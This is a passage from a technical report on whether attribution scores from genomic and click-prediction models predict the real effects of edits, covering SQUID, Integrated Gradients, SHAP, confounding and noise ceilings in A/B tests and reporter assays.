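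### Scores that beat the model's own predictions

*Interpreting cis-regulatory mechanisms from genomic deep neural networks using surrogate models* (Seitz, McCandlish and colleagues, 2024) compared several kinds of score with the measured effects of mutations at the 15 CAGI5 sites. The scores came from three models that predict how open DNA is, and none was trained on reporter assays.

Their own method, SQUID, runs the model on 100,000 mutated versions of a sequence, with about 10% of the letters changed in each. It then fits a simpler formula to the predictions. The formula adds up an effect for each letter and uses a curve to convert the total into a prediction. The curve is needed because activity levels off. Once a binding site has stopped working, damaging it further makes no difference. For one representative sequence, SQUID's formula accounted for 86% of the variation in the model's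 predictions, compared with 58% for a formula without the curve.

The table shows the average correlation between the scores and the measured effects. The gradient scores come from the model's sensitivity at the original sequence. The linear formula leaves out the curve and works much like LIME.

| Model | Gradient | In silico mutagenesis | Linear formula | SQUID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enformer | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
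| Basenji-32 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| ResidualBind-32 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.39 |

The choice of scores mattered at least as much as the choice of model. For Enformer, the correlation ranged from 0.30 to 0.48 depending on the type of score used. With in silico mutagenesis, it ranged from 0.34 to 0.45 depending on the model.

Gradients did worst for every model. Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026) give two likely reasons in their review, *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in a letter, such as from A to slightly less A and slightly more C, but no such DNA exists. And a network can make accurate predictions overall while its output varies erratically between very similar sequences, which makes the gradient at any one sequence unreliable.

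To demonstrate the second problem, Seitz and colleagues trained a network to predict where one transcription factor binds. They saved it after 11 rounds of training and again after 211, by which time its accuracy on new data had levelled off. Gradient scores for the same 100 sequences changed a lot between the two versions, but SQUID's scores changed much less.

SQUID's advantage over in silico mutagenesis is harder to explain. In silico mutagenesis gives exactly what the model predicts for each mutation, so no other score can describe the model's response to a single mutation more faithfully. Yet SQUID's scores were closer to the laboratory results by 0.03 to 0.05, probably because fitting one formula to 100,000 sequences smooths out the model's erratic responses. If so, SQUID's scores matched the laboratory results better because they differed from the model's predictions, and a score that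 agrees better with measured outcomes is not necessarily more faithful to the model.

SQUID's advantage is small, and the team was testing its own method, but the difference was statistically significant for all three models. SQUID also takes far more computing, with 100,000 model runs compared with about 900 for in silico mutagenesis of a 300-letter sequence.

The comparison did not include Integrated Gradients or DeepLIFT. The ICML 2026 audit tested both on DNA, but checked their scores against known binding sites. Reynolds and Pan (2025), in *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics*, tested both on models that predict people's height from their genes, but checked the scores against artificial variants whose effects they had planted. Neither test shows how well the scores predict the measured effect of a mutation.

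### When either binding site is enough

Suppose an enhancer has two binding sites, A and B, and either one is enough for full activity.

| Edit | Activity | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | |
| Destroy site A | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy site B | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy both | 1 | −9 |

Saturation mutagenesis finds no effect at either site because it changes only one letter at a time. In silico mutagenesis with a perfect model also gives zeros, so the scores match the laboratory results exactly. But a zero shows only that the enhancer can work without that site while the other is intact, not that the site has no function.

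With a baseline that has neither site, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values give each site a score of 4.5. These scores correctly attribute the activity to the two sites, but they look wrong when compared with the effects of single mutations. If a mutation destroys site A, A's score falls by 4.5 and site B's score rises by 4.5, because B now gets all the credit. This leakage cancels the whole change in A's score, so the predicted change in activity is zero.

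Movva and colleagues chose DeepLIFT to find important DNA letters, partly because in silico mutagenesis misses redundant sites. But they used in silico mutagenesis to predict the effects of particular mutations.

Besides destroying both sites together, an experimenter can detect redundancy by inserting one site into random sequences, a method Nagai and colleagues describe for experiments on models. This tests whether the site is sufficient to raise activity, whereas removing it tests only whether it is necessary. In the example, adding site A to a sequence with neither site raises the activity from 1 to 10, even though removing it from the original sequence doesn't change the activity.

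Seitz and colleagues looked for redundancy in one of their models, using 50 natural sequences that each had two binding sites for the protein AP-1. On average, destroying both sites lowered the predicted activity by more than the sum of the separate effects, which suggests partial redundancy. In one sequence with three sites, however, destroying one site had a large effect and destroying a second added much less. Having several copies of a site therefore doesn't guarantee that they can replace each other.

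Letters within a binding site often have the opposite relationship, because a single wrong letter can stop the protein from binding. Suppose a seven-letter site adds 9 units of activity, but only if all seven letters are right. Changing any one letter lowers the activity by 9, so laboratory measurements and in silico mutagenesis both give −9 for each. Integrated Gradients, with a baseline that has none of the letters, divides the 9 units among them, so each letter scores about 1.3. In a 14-letter site of the same strength, each letter scores about 0.6. The measured effects are equal at both sites, but the scores make the letters of the longer site look half as important. This lowers the correlation across the enhancer even though the model is perfect and the scores are computed correctly.

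### Making the mutations a model suggests

In the DeepLiver study, Bravo González-Blas and colleagues used their model to design new mutations and then measured their effects, whereas Amazon's test used edits that marketers had already made. They started with 34 mouse liver enhancers and created versions with stronger, weaker or missing binding sites, 455 sequences in all.

Strengthening the sites for HNF1A and HNF4A, two proteins that activate liver genes, raised activity in living mouse livers, as the model predicted. Sites for two other activators had milder effects, and destroying activator sites lowered activity. This is better evidence for acting on a model's suggestions than a correlation with past edits. But biologists have long studied these proteins and might have predicted many of the results without a model.

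The tests on TBX3, a protein that represses genes, are more informative. The team destroyed its binding site in five enhancers and measured their activity in liver-cancer cells. The three enhancers that the model predicted to be active became more active, while the two it predicted to be inactive stayed inactive. In this small sample, the model correctly identified both the repressive site and the enhancers in which destroying it would increase activity. A negative score on a repressor's site therefore suggests a useful edit only if other sites can drive activity once the repressor is gone.

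Researchers have also used models to design whole enhancers. DeepSTARR predicts how active 249-letter stretches of DNA are in fruit-fly cells. Its developers used the model to find rules about binding sites, then used those rules to design new enhancers with activities from 0.8 to 630. *AI-Assisted Rational Design and Activity Prediction of Biological Elements* reports a correlation of 0.74 between DeepSTARR's predictions and measurements, but this is across different stretches of DNA rather than small edits to one stretch.

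### Wrong directions in personal genomes

Two people with slightly different DNA around the same gene form a natural edit pair, and the outcome is the gene's activity in each person's tissue. Unlike a reporter assay, this comparison measures the effects of variants in their normal place on the chromosome, though usually of several variants at once.

In *Benchmarking of deep neural networks for predicting personal gene expression from DNA*, Sasse, Ng and colleagues (2023) tested Enformer on the genomes and brain tissue of 839 people. Enformer was good at predicting which genes are more active than others, with a correlation of 0.58 across 13,397 genes. When it predicted which people had higher activity of a given gene, the average correlation was 0.01 across 6,825 genes.

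Despite that average, some genes had strong positive or negative correlations. For the gene DDX11, the correlation was 0.85, and Enformer relied on the same variant that statistical analysis had identified as the cause. For GSTM3, it was −0.49, so people with higher predicted activity tended to have lower measured activity. Of the 598 genes with a statistically significant correlation, 195 had a negative one.

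To find the cause, Sasse and colleagues computed in silico mutagenesis scores for the variants near 256 genes. In 85% of these genes, five or fewer variants accounted for most of the predicted differences between people. Where the predictions were in the wrong direction, almost all of these variants had scores with the opposite sign to their observed association with gene activity. A variant's association can be due to a neighbouring variant that people inherit with it. But Enformer's scores describe the variant's own effect, so Sasse and colleagues consider a mismatch in sign strong evidence that the model is wrong.

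The DNA did contain usable information. PrediXcan, a simple linear method trained on differences between people, had an average correlation of 0.26 across 1,570 genes, compared with 0.02 for Enformer. None of PrediXcan's statistically significant correlations was negative.

Huang, Shuai and colleagues (2023), in *Personal transcriptome variation is poorly explained by current genomic deep learning models*, found the same problem in four models, including Enformer, using data from 421 people. The average correlation between predicted and measured gene activity across people was close to zero for every model. For the gene SNHG5, three models got the direction wrong and one got it right. In general, the models agreed more about the strength of a gene's correlation than about whether it was positive or negative. They could often detect that a variant affected a gene's activity without correctly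 predicting whether it raised or lowered it.

AlphaGenome does better than Enformer. *AlphaGenome Enhances Personal Gene Expression Prediction but Retains Key Limitations* (Shen, 2025) compared the two on 3,430 gene-tissue combinations, covering 300 genes. AlphaGenome's correlation across people was negative in 971 of them (28%), compared with 1,873 (55%) for Enformer. For one gene in lung tissue, the correlation was −0.81 with Enformer and +0.82 with AlphaGenome. Shen deliberately included genes whose activity is hard to predict from DNA, and for those the sign of the correlation may be little more than chance. Simpler methods trained on differences between people did better overall than AlphaGenome.

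The SQUID scores that had a correlation of 0.48 with the CAGI5 measurements also came from Enformer. The model can do reasonably well there and fail on people's genomes partly because, as Huang and colleagues point out, reporter assays lack the surroundings that a gene has on its chromosome. Also, a correlation over all the mutations in an enhancer can be fairly high if the scores pick out the letters that matter, even if some of the signs are wrong.

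For example, suppose 20 of 100 mutations are in binding sites. Of those 20, 18 lower activity by 4 and two raise it by 4, while the other 80 have no effect. Scores that predict a fall of 4 for all 20 have a correlation of 0.77 with the measurements, despite being wrong about both increases. If two people differ only by one of the mutations that raise activity, the scores predict the wrong person to have the more active gene. Sasse and colleagues therefore recommend checking the sign and size of predicted effects separately for each gene.

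## When scores and outcomes disagree, is the attribution wrong or the model?

When Enformer's scores for people's DNA variants had the wrong sign, Sasse and colleagues could conclude that the model was wrong, because they had used in silico mutagenesis, which gives exactly the change the model predicts. Integrated Gradients and Kernel SHAP scores don't necessarily equal that change, so when they disagree with the measured outcome, the attribution, the model or both may be wrong.

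### Splitting the disagreement

The predicted change separates the two. For any edit pair,

$$\text{score change} - \text{outcome change} = \underbrace{(\text{score change} - \text{predicted change})}_{\text{attribution gap}} + \underbrace{(\text{predicted change} - \text{outcome change})}_{\text{model error}}.$$

For the banner about unlimited songs, the score change was +0.6, the predicted change +0.7 and the outcome change +0.4. The attribution gap of −0.1 partly cancels the model error of +0.3, so the total disagreement of +0.2 understates the model error.

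Correctly computed scores can still leave an attribution gap. With an additive method and a fixed baseline, the gap is the leakage with its sign reversed, and the scores for the redundant DNA sites leaked even though they were computed correctly. The gap measures how well the score change approximates the predicted change. The model error includes any chance error in the measured click rates.

The two parts can cancel out over a whole dataset. The table adds some predicted changes to the four edit pairs from the beginning of this report, whose score changes correlated at 0.90 with the outcome changes.

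| Edit pair | Score change | Predicted change | Outcome change | Attribution gap | Model error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.6 | +0.9 | +0.4 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| 2 | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.3 | +0.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| 3 | −0.1 | +0.2 | −0.2 | −0.3 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| 4 | −0.3 | −0.6 | −0.1 | +0.3 | −0.5 | −0.2 |

In absolute value, the attribution gap averages 0.25 and the model error averages 0.40, but the two partly cancel, so their total averages only 0.15. This makes the scores look more accurate than the model they describe, whose predicted changes have a correlation of only 0.65 with the outcome changes.

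Additive scores can be closer to real outcomes than the model's own predictions when the model exaggerates interactions. The two-phrase banner's model was $2a + b + 3ab$. Suppose real visitors care less about the combination, and the true clicks are $2a + b + 1.5ab$. Deleting "Free trial" from the full banner then loses 3.5 clicks, while the model predicts a loss of 5. The phrase's Integrated Gradients score is also 3.5, because the method gives each phrase half of the joint clicks, which the model overstated by a factor of two. For five of the six molecular properties in the earlier table, however, Integrated Gradients added more error than Ji's standard network had made.

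### Four cases

Suppose an edit raises the click rate by 0.4 percentage points. We don't yet know whether the scores accurately reflect the model's behavior or whether the model correctly predicted the edit's effect.

| | Score change | Predicted change | Outcome change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful scores, right model | +0.4 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Faithful scores, wrong model | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.4 |
| Unfaithful scores, right model | −0.5 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
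| Unfaithful scores, wrong model | +0.4 | −0.5 | +0.4 |

When scores and outcomes disagree, a tester who compares only those two can't tell whether the scores faithfully describe a wrong model or misdescribe a right one. In both cases the score is −0.5 and the measured outcome is +0.4. The two cases where scores and outcomes agree also look identical, although in one of them the scores are unrelated to the model.

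In *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, Penzel and Denzler deliberately trained two biased networks to tell cats from dogs, one using only dark-furred cats and light-furred dogs, and the other with the colours reversed. They trained a third network on the original mixture. Then they used an image generator to change an animal's fur colour gradually and ran the networks on each picture. On a light-furred dog, both biased networks changed their predictions as the fur darkened, but the unbiased one did not. Across all the dark-furred cats in the test set, lightening the fur moved the biased networks' outputs by an average of 0.47 and 0.31 percentage points per step, compared with 0.15 for the unbiased network.

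A faithful attribution method should give fur colour a large score in the biased networks. Dyeing a dog's fur doesn't change its species, so those scores would fail any test against real-world outcomes. Correct scores for the X-ray watermark would fail such a test too.

Scores produced without using the model can pass the outcome test, as in the earlier example of the experienced copywriter. A program that always marked faces, large buttons and bright colours as important might pass on some sites even if the model relied entirely on the small print.

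Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, object to this kind of comparison in general. They distinguish several meanings of "this feature doesn't matter". The model's function may not depend on the feature, the feature may carry no information about the outcome, or changing the feature may have no effect on the outcome. Integrated Gradients addresses only the first. They argue that researchers should judge a method by the question it is meant to answer, and rank methods only when they all address the same question.

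This is a valid objection to calling the method that wins an outcome test the most faithful. It is a weaker objection to the test itself, because marketers do use the scores to decide what to change. A test can show that a tool is unsuitable for a common use even if its inventors never recommended that use.

### True to the model or true to the data?

Users of Shapley values have long disagreed about whether scores should describe the model or the world, and the two sides fill in absent features differently. Interventional methods fill them in without regard to the features that are present, while observational methods use values that usually accompany those features. In the earlier example of a model that used only "Free trial", the interventional method gave "Unlimited songs" a score of zero, while the observational method gave it half the credit because the two phrases always appeared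 together.

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues for interventional scores, because an observational score like the one for "Unlimited songs" is no evidence that the model uses the feature.

Janzing and colleagues treat the model's inputs as causes of its output. Setting one input by hand breaks its connection with the others, so the others should keep their usual distribution. This requires no knowledge of real-world causes, since the only causal relation involved is inside the computer, and they say that the output in their analysis is not a property of the external world. The argument is convincing for how a model responds to changed inputs, but it leaves open what visitors will do. Their experiments add little support. Interventional scores came closer to the correct ones on linear models, but they had defined the correct score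 as the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average, which is what the interventional method calculates for a linear model.

Chen and colleagues defend both interventional and observational scores, each for its own purpose. They trained a model on data from the lending site LendingClub to predict which borrowers would default. They then tried to lower each applicant's predicted risk by setting up to ten features to their average values, starting with the highest-scoring features. Following the interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk far more than following the observational one, because the model hardly used some of the features with high observational scores.

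The biology example combined real measurements of gene activity from leukaemia patients with a simulated drug response that depended on 40 randomly chosen genes out of 1,000, plus noise. The model was a Lasso regression, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Here the observational ranking included more of the 40 genes. It spreads credit across each correlated group, so the right gene still appears in the ranking when the regression picks the wrong one.

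Replacing Lasso with Elastic Net, a regression that spreads weight across correlated genes, had much the same effect as using observational scores. The interventional scores found more of the right genes than they had with Lasso. Fitting Elastic Net took seconds, while calculating the observational scores took six hours. The advantage of observational scores in this experiment therefore came largely from making up for a weakness of the model, and using a better model was a faster remedy.

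Neither experiment tests what happens in the real world after an edit. The loan experiment measured the bank's predicted risk, not whether applicants would repay. In the gene experiment, the observational method also assigned importance to genes that merely varied together with the 40, and editing one of those would have no effect. Attributions that are "true to the data" reflect patterns in past data, so they are useful for choosing what to test but poor at predicting the effect of any single edit.

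Chen and colleagues give an extreme case from a health survey of 25,535 people. Their model predicted death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Observational scores also gave weight to body mass index, although the model never received it. Such scores might help an auditor check whether a model depends indirectly on a feature that its makers left out, such as ethnicity. But changing a person's recorded body mass index can't change the prediction, so the score is wrong as a guide to how the prediction would change.

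Sarpong and Commey mention a compromise that avoids the unrealistic combinations of features created by interventional scores, by doing the interventional calculation with only realistic ones. The dispute disappears when the features are independent of each other, because both methods then give the same scores. The features of past web pages are rarely close to independent, since designers combine words, pictures and discounts deliberately.

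### The banner that runs only in sale weeks

Suppose a shop puts a red banner on its web page in every sale week and no other week. The page gets a click rate of 4% in sale weeks and 2% in ordinary weeks, but the banner has no effect on clicks. The sale is a confounder, a common cause of the banner's presence and the extra clicks. A model trained on the page's contents without the sale dates will add 2 percentage points to its predicted click rate when the banner is present.

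When the baseline is a page without the banner, Integrated Gradients correctly gives the banner a score of +2.0. The marketer then adds the banner in an ordinary week. The score change and the predicted change are both +2.0, but the outcome change is 0. The attribution gap is zero and the model error is +2.0, so switching to another attribution method won't help.

Adding sale weeks as an input to the model won't help either if the banner and the sales always coincide. The model fits past data equally well whether it attributes 2 points to the sale, 2 points to the banner or 1 point to each. The data can separate the two effects only if the shop sometimes ran one without the other. Suppose the banner ran in eight of ten sale weeks and one of ten ordinary weeks, and the average click rate was 3.8% with the banner and 2.4% without it. A model without sale weeks as an input would still attribute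 1.4 points to the banner. Comparing weeks with and without the banner separately for sale weeks and ordinary weeks gives the banner's correct effect, which is zero.

The general formula for this correction, which Janzing and colleagues take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, averages over the other causes $z$ as often as they occur overall, whatever the value of $x$:

$$E[Y \mid \text{do}(X = x)] = \sum_z E[Y \mid X = x, Z = z]\,P(Z = z).$$

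The "do" means that somebody sets $X$ to $x$ instead of observing it. If half the weeks have sales, the expected click rate is ½ × 4% + ½ × 2% = 3% with or without the banner. The correction works only if the shop has recorded every common cause, including those that are easy to overlook, such as an old email campaign.

A feature can also predict an outcome because the outcome caused it. Kaeberlein and Alikanhi (2025) used this deliberately in *Reversing Causal Assumptions*. They trained a network on 23,801 comments by American football fans to predict each team's chance of winning when the comment was written, then scored the words. "Terrible" and "worst" scored about −0.03 with a method that removes one word at a time, and "catch" and "drive" scored about +0.03. They interpreted the scores as evidence of how fans react to winning and losing. Removing "terrible" from a comment would raise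 the predicted chance of winning but would not affect the game.

The network's typical error was also about 27 percentage points, so the scores are modest evidence even about fans. But a perfectly accurate network would have the same problem. In the four cases above, the model has to correctly predict what happens after an edit, and high accuracy on unedited examples doesn't show that it can.

### What randomisation repairs

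An A/B test keeps the sale from distorting the comparison, because both groups of visitors come in the same week. Raskutti and colleagues state three conditions under which a feature is associated with an outcome exactly when it has a causal effect on that outcome. People must be assigned to versions at random, the outcome recorded for each person must be the one that their version produces, and every version being compared must have some chance of being assigned.

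Under these conditions, the outcome change is a fair measure of the whole edit's effect, apart from chance variation. The predicted change comes from a model that may have learned from different comparisons. Kong and colleagues trained their network to minimise the squared error of each item's click rate, across items from many experiments in many places. Each experiment randomly assigned visitors to versions, but pages in different experiments also differed in ways that were not randomised, such as whether they ran in December or had the best spot on the site.

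Those differences between experiments can easily dominate the training. Suppose click rates vary with a standard deviation of 1.0 percentage point between experiments and 0.1 points between versions within an experiment. The versions then account for only about 1% of the total variance, so a model could explain the other 99% without learning anything about edits. Training on the difference between two versions of the same page would avoid much of this problem, because the model would learn mainly from the randomised comparisons. Kong and colleagues say they want to learn causal effects by interpreting their model, but they leave models designed for causal questions to future work.

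Randomising visitors also doesn't separate the effects of changes that a designer made together. To separate them, the shop would have to assign the new words and the new picture independently, which gives four versions of the page. Even then, averages can mislead. Raskutti and colleagues give the example of two coin-flip features and an outcome that occurs only when they differ. Neither feature is related to the outcome on average, yet switching either one always changes it. A button colour might behave like this if it attracted clicks on light pages and lost them on dark ones. An edit pair would show the colour's effect on the page tested, but not that the effect reverses on the other kind of page.

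The edit may also have an effect just because it is new. Raskutti and colleagues note that in gene experiments, cells react to being disturbed whichever gene the experimenter switches off, and that a model can look good by predicting only this shared reaction. Regular visitors to a website may likewise click on anything unfamiliar. If every new version gets the same boost, a harmful edit may look like an improvement for a few weeks, and the Pearson correlation won't show it. A harmless edit can serve as a control here too.

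### What additive scores can't reveal about a model

So far, the faithful scores have at least allowed correct conclusions about the model. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* proves that additive scores often can't guarantee even that. The theorem has three main conditions:

- The method is additive and linear. In the precise form that the proof uses, linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and SHAP both qualify.
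- The baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks are.

The user wants to know which of two behaviours the model has near the current input, for example whether its output rises or falls when a feature increases. Let $p_A$ be the lowest probability, over all models with behaviour A, that the user correctly answers "A", and let $p_B$ be the same for behaviour B. If the user has only the scores to go on, then

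$$p_A + p_B \le 1.$$

Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1. So in the worst case, the user can do no better than a coin.

An example with one feature, the height of a headline, and a baseline of no headline shows the idea behind the proof. One model predicts 0.1 extra clicks per thousand showings for every pixel, so a 40-pixel headline adds 4. Another predicts 0.2 extra clicks for each pixel up to 30 and 0.2 fewer for each pixel after that, which also adds 4 at 40 pixels. Additivity requires a score of 4 for both models. Enlarging the headline from there raises the first model's prediction and lowers the second's, so the score alone can't show which way the prediction will move.

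Models this awkward might be rare in practice, so the paper also covers averages and real networks. For a simple family of curves, $f(x) = ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, the score at $x = 1$ has the wrong sign for between a quarter and half of the curves, given a suitable baseline. The team also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the scores predicted which way the model's output moved and whether it moved much at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every case. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did much better on the images.

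These results are narrower than the word "impossibility" suggests. The theorem covers the worst case, so it shows only that the scores come with no guarantee. For linear models, the scores are reliable. The experiments used small changes, which for images meant single pixels, while a marketer replaces a whole phrase or picture. The theorem also requires a feature with a range of values, so it doesn't cover a phrase that is either present or absent, although the earlier example of two competing offers showed that signs can be wrong there too. The proof doesn't address outcomes, and scores from one particular model may still track clicks well over a particular set of edits.

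The paper's own advice is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then run the model repeatedly. If the prediction can't change by more than $L$ times the change in a feature, then $n$ runs at random values within a distance $\delta$ will detect a response of at least $\varepsilon$ with probability

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five runs are enough for a probability of 92%. The number of runs needed grows quickly when features vary together, reaching about 20,000 for ten features.

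### Why not just rerun the model?

If both versions in an edit pair exist, the model can predict a click rate for each in just two runs, and subtracting one from the other gives the predicted change with no leakage. Integrated Gradients takes far more computing and gives a less direct answer, which is a serious objection to using changes in attribution scores at all.

The objection holds when the decision is which of two finished pages to publish. The scores can improve on the predicted change only if errors happen to cancel. If both pages already have additive scores with the same baseline, the difference between their full totals is the predicted change, so each total needs to include all of the page's scores, not just those for the edited parts.

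Scores are more useful before the new version exists, when a marketer has to choose what to edit. Even then, rerunning the model is often practical. If a page has 20 phrases and each has 50 possible replacements, a computer can try all 1,000 single edits. Scores can narrow the search when there are many more combinations, such as the 475,000 ways to change two phrases at once, or when an edit takes work to prepare, such as a new picture that has to be designed before the model can be run on it.

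Scores can also help to locate a cause. If a designer changed five things at once, the model predicts their combined effect as a single number, and the scores divide that number among the five. Undoing the changes one at a time takes five more runs, and trying every combination takes 32 runs in all. With 20 changes, there are more than a million combinations, so a shortcut becomes attractive. But the scores divide the model's prediction, not the measured result. If the model predicted a rise and clicks fell, the scores won't identify what put visitors off, but they may show which feature the model overrates. In the sale-week example, the scores attribute the whole unfulfilled gain of 2 points to the red banner, so an engineer knows where to look.

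Attribution scores have some uses of their own, so they are worth testing against outcomes, but every such test should include the model's predicted change for comparison. The test requires three correlations over the same edit pairs: scores with outcomes, predictions with outcomes, and scores with predictions. If predictions correlate with outcomes at 0.5 and scores at only 0.2, the attribution has lost information that was in the model's predictions. If both correlations with outcomes are near zero but scores and predictions agree closely, the model is the problem. If scores correlate with outcomes clearly better than predictions do, errors may be cancelling out, or the scores may reflect something other than the model.

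Without these comparisons, a ranking of attribution methods can be almost meaningless. Let $r_{sp}$ be the correlation between score changes and predicted changes, and $r_{py}$ the correlation between predicted changes and outcome changes. The correlation between scores and outcomes must then lie within

$$r_{sp}\,r_{py} \pm \sqrt{(1 - r_{sp}^2)(1 - r_{py}^2)}.$$

Suppose the scores follow the model closely, with $r_{sp} = 0.9$. If the model is weak, with $r_{py} = 0.3$, the scores' correlation with outcomes can be anywhere from −0.15 to 0.69, so two equally faithful methods could rank first and last. If the model is good, with $r_{py} = 0.9$, the range is 0.62 to 1.00.

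The pairwise accuracy that Kong and colleagues report is relevant to the model error. They write that it compares each control with its own treatments, but their pseudo-code counts every pair of items in the dataset. That is a much easier task, because many of those pairs come from different places on the site. Their table of attribution methods has no row for the predicted change. Adding one would have needed no new experiments and hardly any computing, since the model had already made a prediction for every page.

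## How much can noisy outcomes show, and how many edits are needed?

Even a perfect model's predicted changes wouldn't have a correlation of 1 with the measured changes, because chance affects every measured click rate. Two identical pages with 10,000 views each will rarely get the same number of clicks. To interpret a correlation of 0.35, a tester therefore needs to know what correlation a perfect model would reach.

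### The noise ceiling

A measured outcome change is the edit's true effect $T$ plus a chance error $e$ that is unrelated to $T$. The reliability of the measurement is the share of its variance that comes from true differences between edits:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_e^2}.$$

A perfect predictor gives $T$ itself. Because the error is unrelated to $T$, the covariance of $T$ with the measurement is just $\sigma_T^2$, and the correlation is

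$$\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T\sqrt{\sigma_T^2 + \sigma_e^2}} = \sqrt{\text{reliability}}.$$

The noise ceiling is the highest correlation that perfect scores could be expected to reach with noisy outcomes, and it equals the square root of the outcomes' reliability. For an A/B test, *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (2026) gives the usual formula for the noise variance $\sigma_e^2$, which divides each version's variance by its number of visitors and adds the two results. With a click rate of 5% and 10,000 views per version, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95 / 10{,}000}$, or about 0.31 percentage points. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the reliability is 0.49 and the ceiling is about 0.70, so a correlation of 0.35 is half the ceiling. With 100,000 views per version, the ceiling rises to about 0.95.

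A tester can estimate the spread of the true effects by subtracting the noise variance from the variance of the measured changes. If the measured changes have a standard deviation of 0.43 points, their variance is 0.185. Subtracting a noise variance of 0.095 leaves 0.09, so the estimated standard deviation of the true effects is 0.3 points.

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) studies a closely related problem at Spotify, which is when a score computed offline can replace an A/B test. If the score changes and the outcome changes contain independent noise, the observed squared correlation is the true one multiplied by both reliabilities. Kernel SHAP's scores are noisy because its sampling makes them vary from run to run. I would correct for the noise in the clicks but not in the scores, because a marketer who runs Kernel SHAP once has to act on the noisy scores.

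The correction can also show that noise doesn't explain a weak correlation. Schultzberg had a language model rate how clearly Upworthy headlines described what readers would get, then compared the ratings with clicks in 183 tests. The reliability of the click differences was 0.74, so the ceiling on the correlation was about 0.86. After correction for noise, the ratings still explained only 2.3% of the variation in true effects, a correlation of about 0.15.

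### When the laboratory measures twice

Laboratories often repeat the whole experiment. If two runs have independent errors of equal size, the correlation between their results is the reliability of a single run. In the reporter assay used to train MPRA-DragoNN, this correlation averaged 0.40.

Movva and colleagues compared their model with the average of two runs, which is more reliable than either. With $r$ for the correlation between runs, the reliability of the average is

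$$\frac{2r}{1+r} = \frac{0.8}{1.4} \approx 0.57,$$

and the ceiling is about 0.76. The model's best correlation, 0.28, is little more than a third of that.

Movva and colleagues describe the model as on par with the agreement between runs. They divide the model's correlation of 0.28 by the correlation between runs in the same experimental condition and get 61%, so those runs must have correlated at about 0.46. The ceiling for a perfect predictor in that condition is then about 0.79, and the model reached 35% of it. Agreement between runs is too low a benchmark because both runs contain errors that a perfect predictor would not have.

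These ceilings are approximations, because the derivation applies to Pearson correlations and the published figures are rank correlations. They may also be too high. Each stretch of DNA had its own barcode, and if a barcode affected the RNA count, it would do so in both runs. The results of the two runs would then be similar partly because of barcode effects, which no model could predict from the DNA stretch alone.

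### Signs and squared errors

Noise also limits how often predictions can match the sign of the measured change. If true effects are normally distributed around zero, a perfect predictor of the true effects matches the measured sign in about 75% of tests with 10,000 views per version and about 90% of tests with 100,000.

Hut and Masoero (2026), in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, used language-model agents to simulate the customers in 67 past marketing tests from a large online shop. The agents predicted the sign of the effect correctly in 70% of tests. Always guessing "positive" would have been right in 57%, and two runs of the same test would have agreed on the sign in an estimated 69%. They use 69% as the limit for any forecast no more informative than a rerun. A perfect forecast could exceed this limit, for the same reason as in the reporter assay. If it matches each run with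 probability $q$, two runs agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, which equals 0.69 when $q$ is about 0.81.

Squared error is easier to correct. Independent noise adds the same amount, on average, to every method's squared error, so it doesn't systematically favour any of them. Hut and Masoero subtract the noise variance to estimate the error against the true effect. *Meta-Analysis of Randomized Experiments with Applications to Heavy-Tailed Response Data*, by Tripuraneni, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues, likewise compares estimation methods by treating the noisy but unbiased difference from a held-out part of the data as the correct answer.

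### Picking the winner

Suppose a shop tests ten treatments that are all identical to the control, with a click rate of 5% and 10,000 views each. Each measured rate has a standard error of 0.22 percentage points. The highest of ten independent normal errors averages 1.54 standard deviations above zero, so the treatment with the highest measured rate will appear about 0.34 percentage points better than the control by luck alone.

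In headline tests that Chartbeat runs for publishers, the winning headline typically beats the test's average by about 23% with two versions and by more than 50% with five. If all headlines came from the same normal distribution, a 23% lead with two versions would become about 47% with five, so testing more versions could explain most of the growth without any improvement in the writing.

The rule for choosing pairs also changes the noise ceiling. The table shows the correlation that a perfect predictor would get for the site with 10,000 views per version, assuming true effects have a standard deviation of 0.3 points around zero.

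| Pairs in the test | Correlation of a perfect predictor |
|---|---|
| One treatment per control, chosen at random | 0.70 |
| Only the best-performing of ten treatments | 0.44 |
| Only pairs with a statistically significant difference | 0.88 |

Kong and colleagues kept only the best treatment for each control, so their correlations may be lower than if they had chosen treatments at random. Selecting the best treatments makes the outcome changes more alike but does not reduce the noise in the control. Keeping only significant differences raises correlations instead, because it removes the small differences whose measured values are mostly noise. Correlations from datasets with different selection rules are therefore not comparable.

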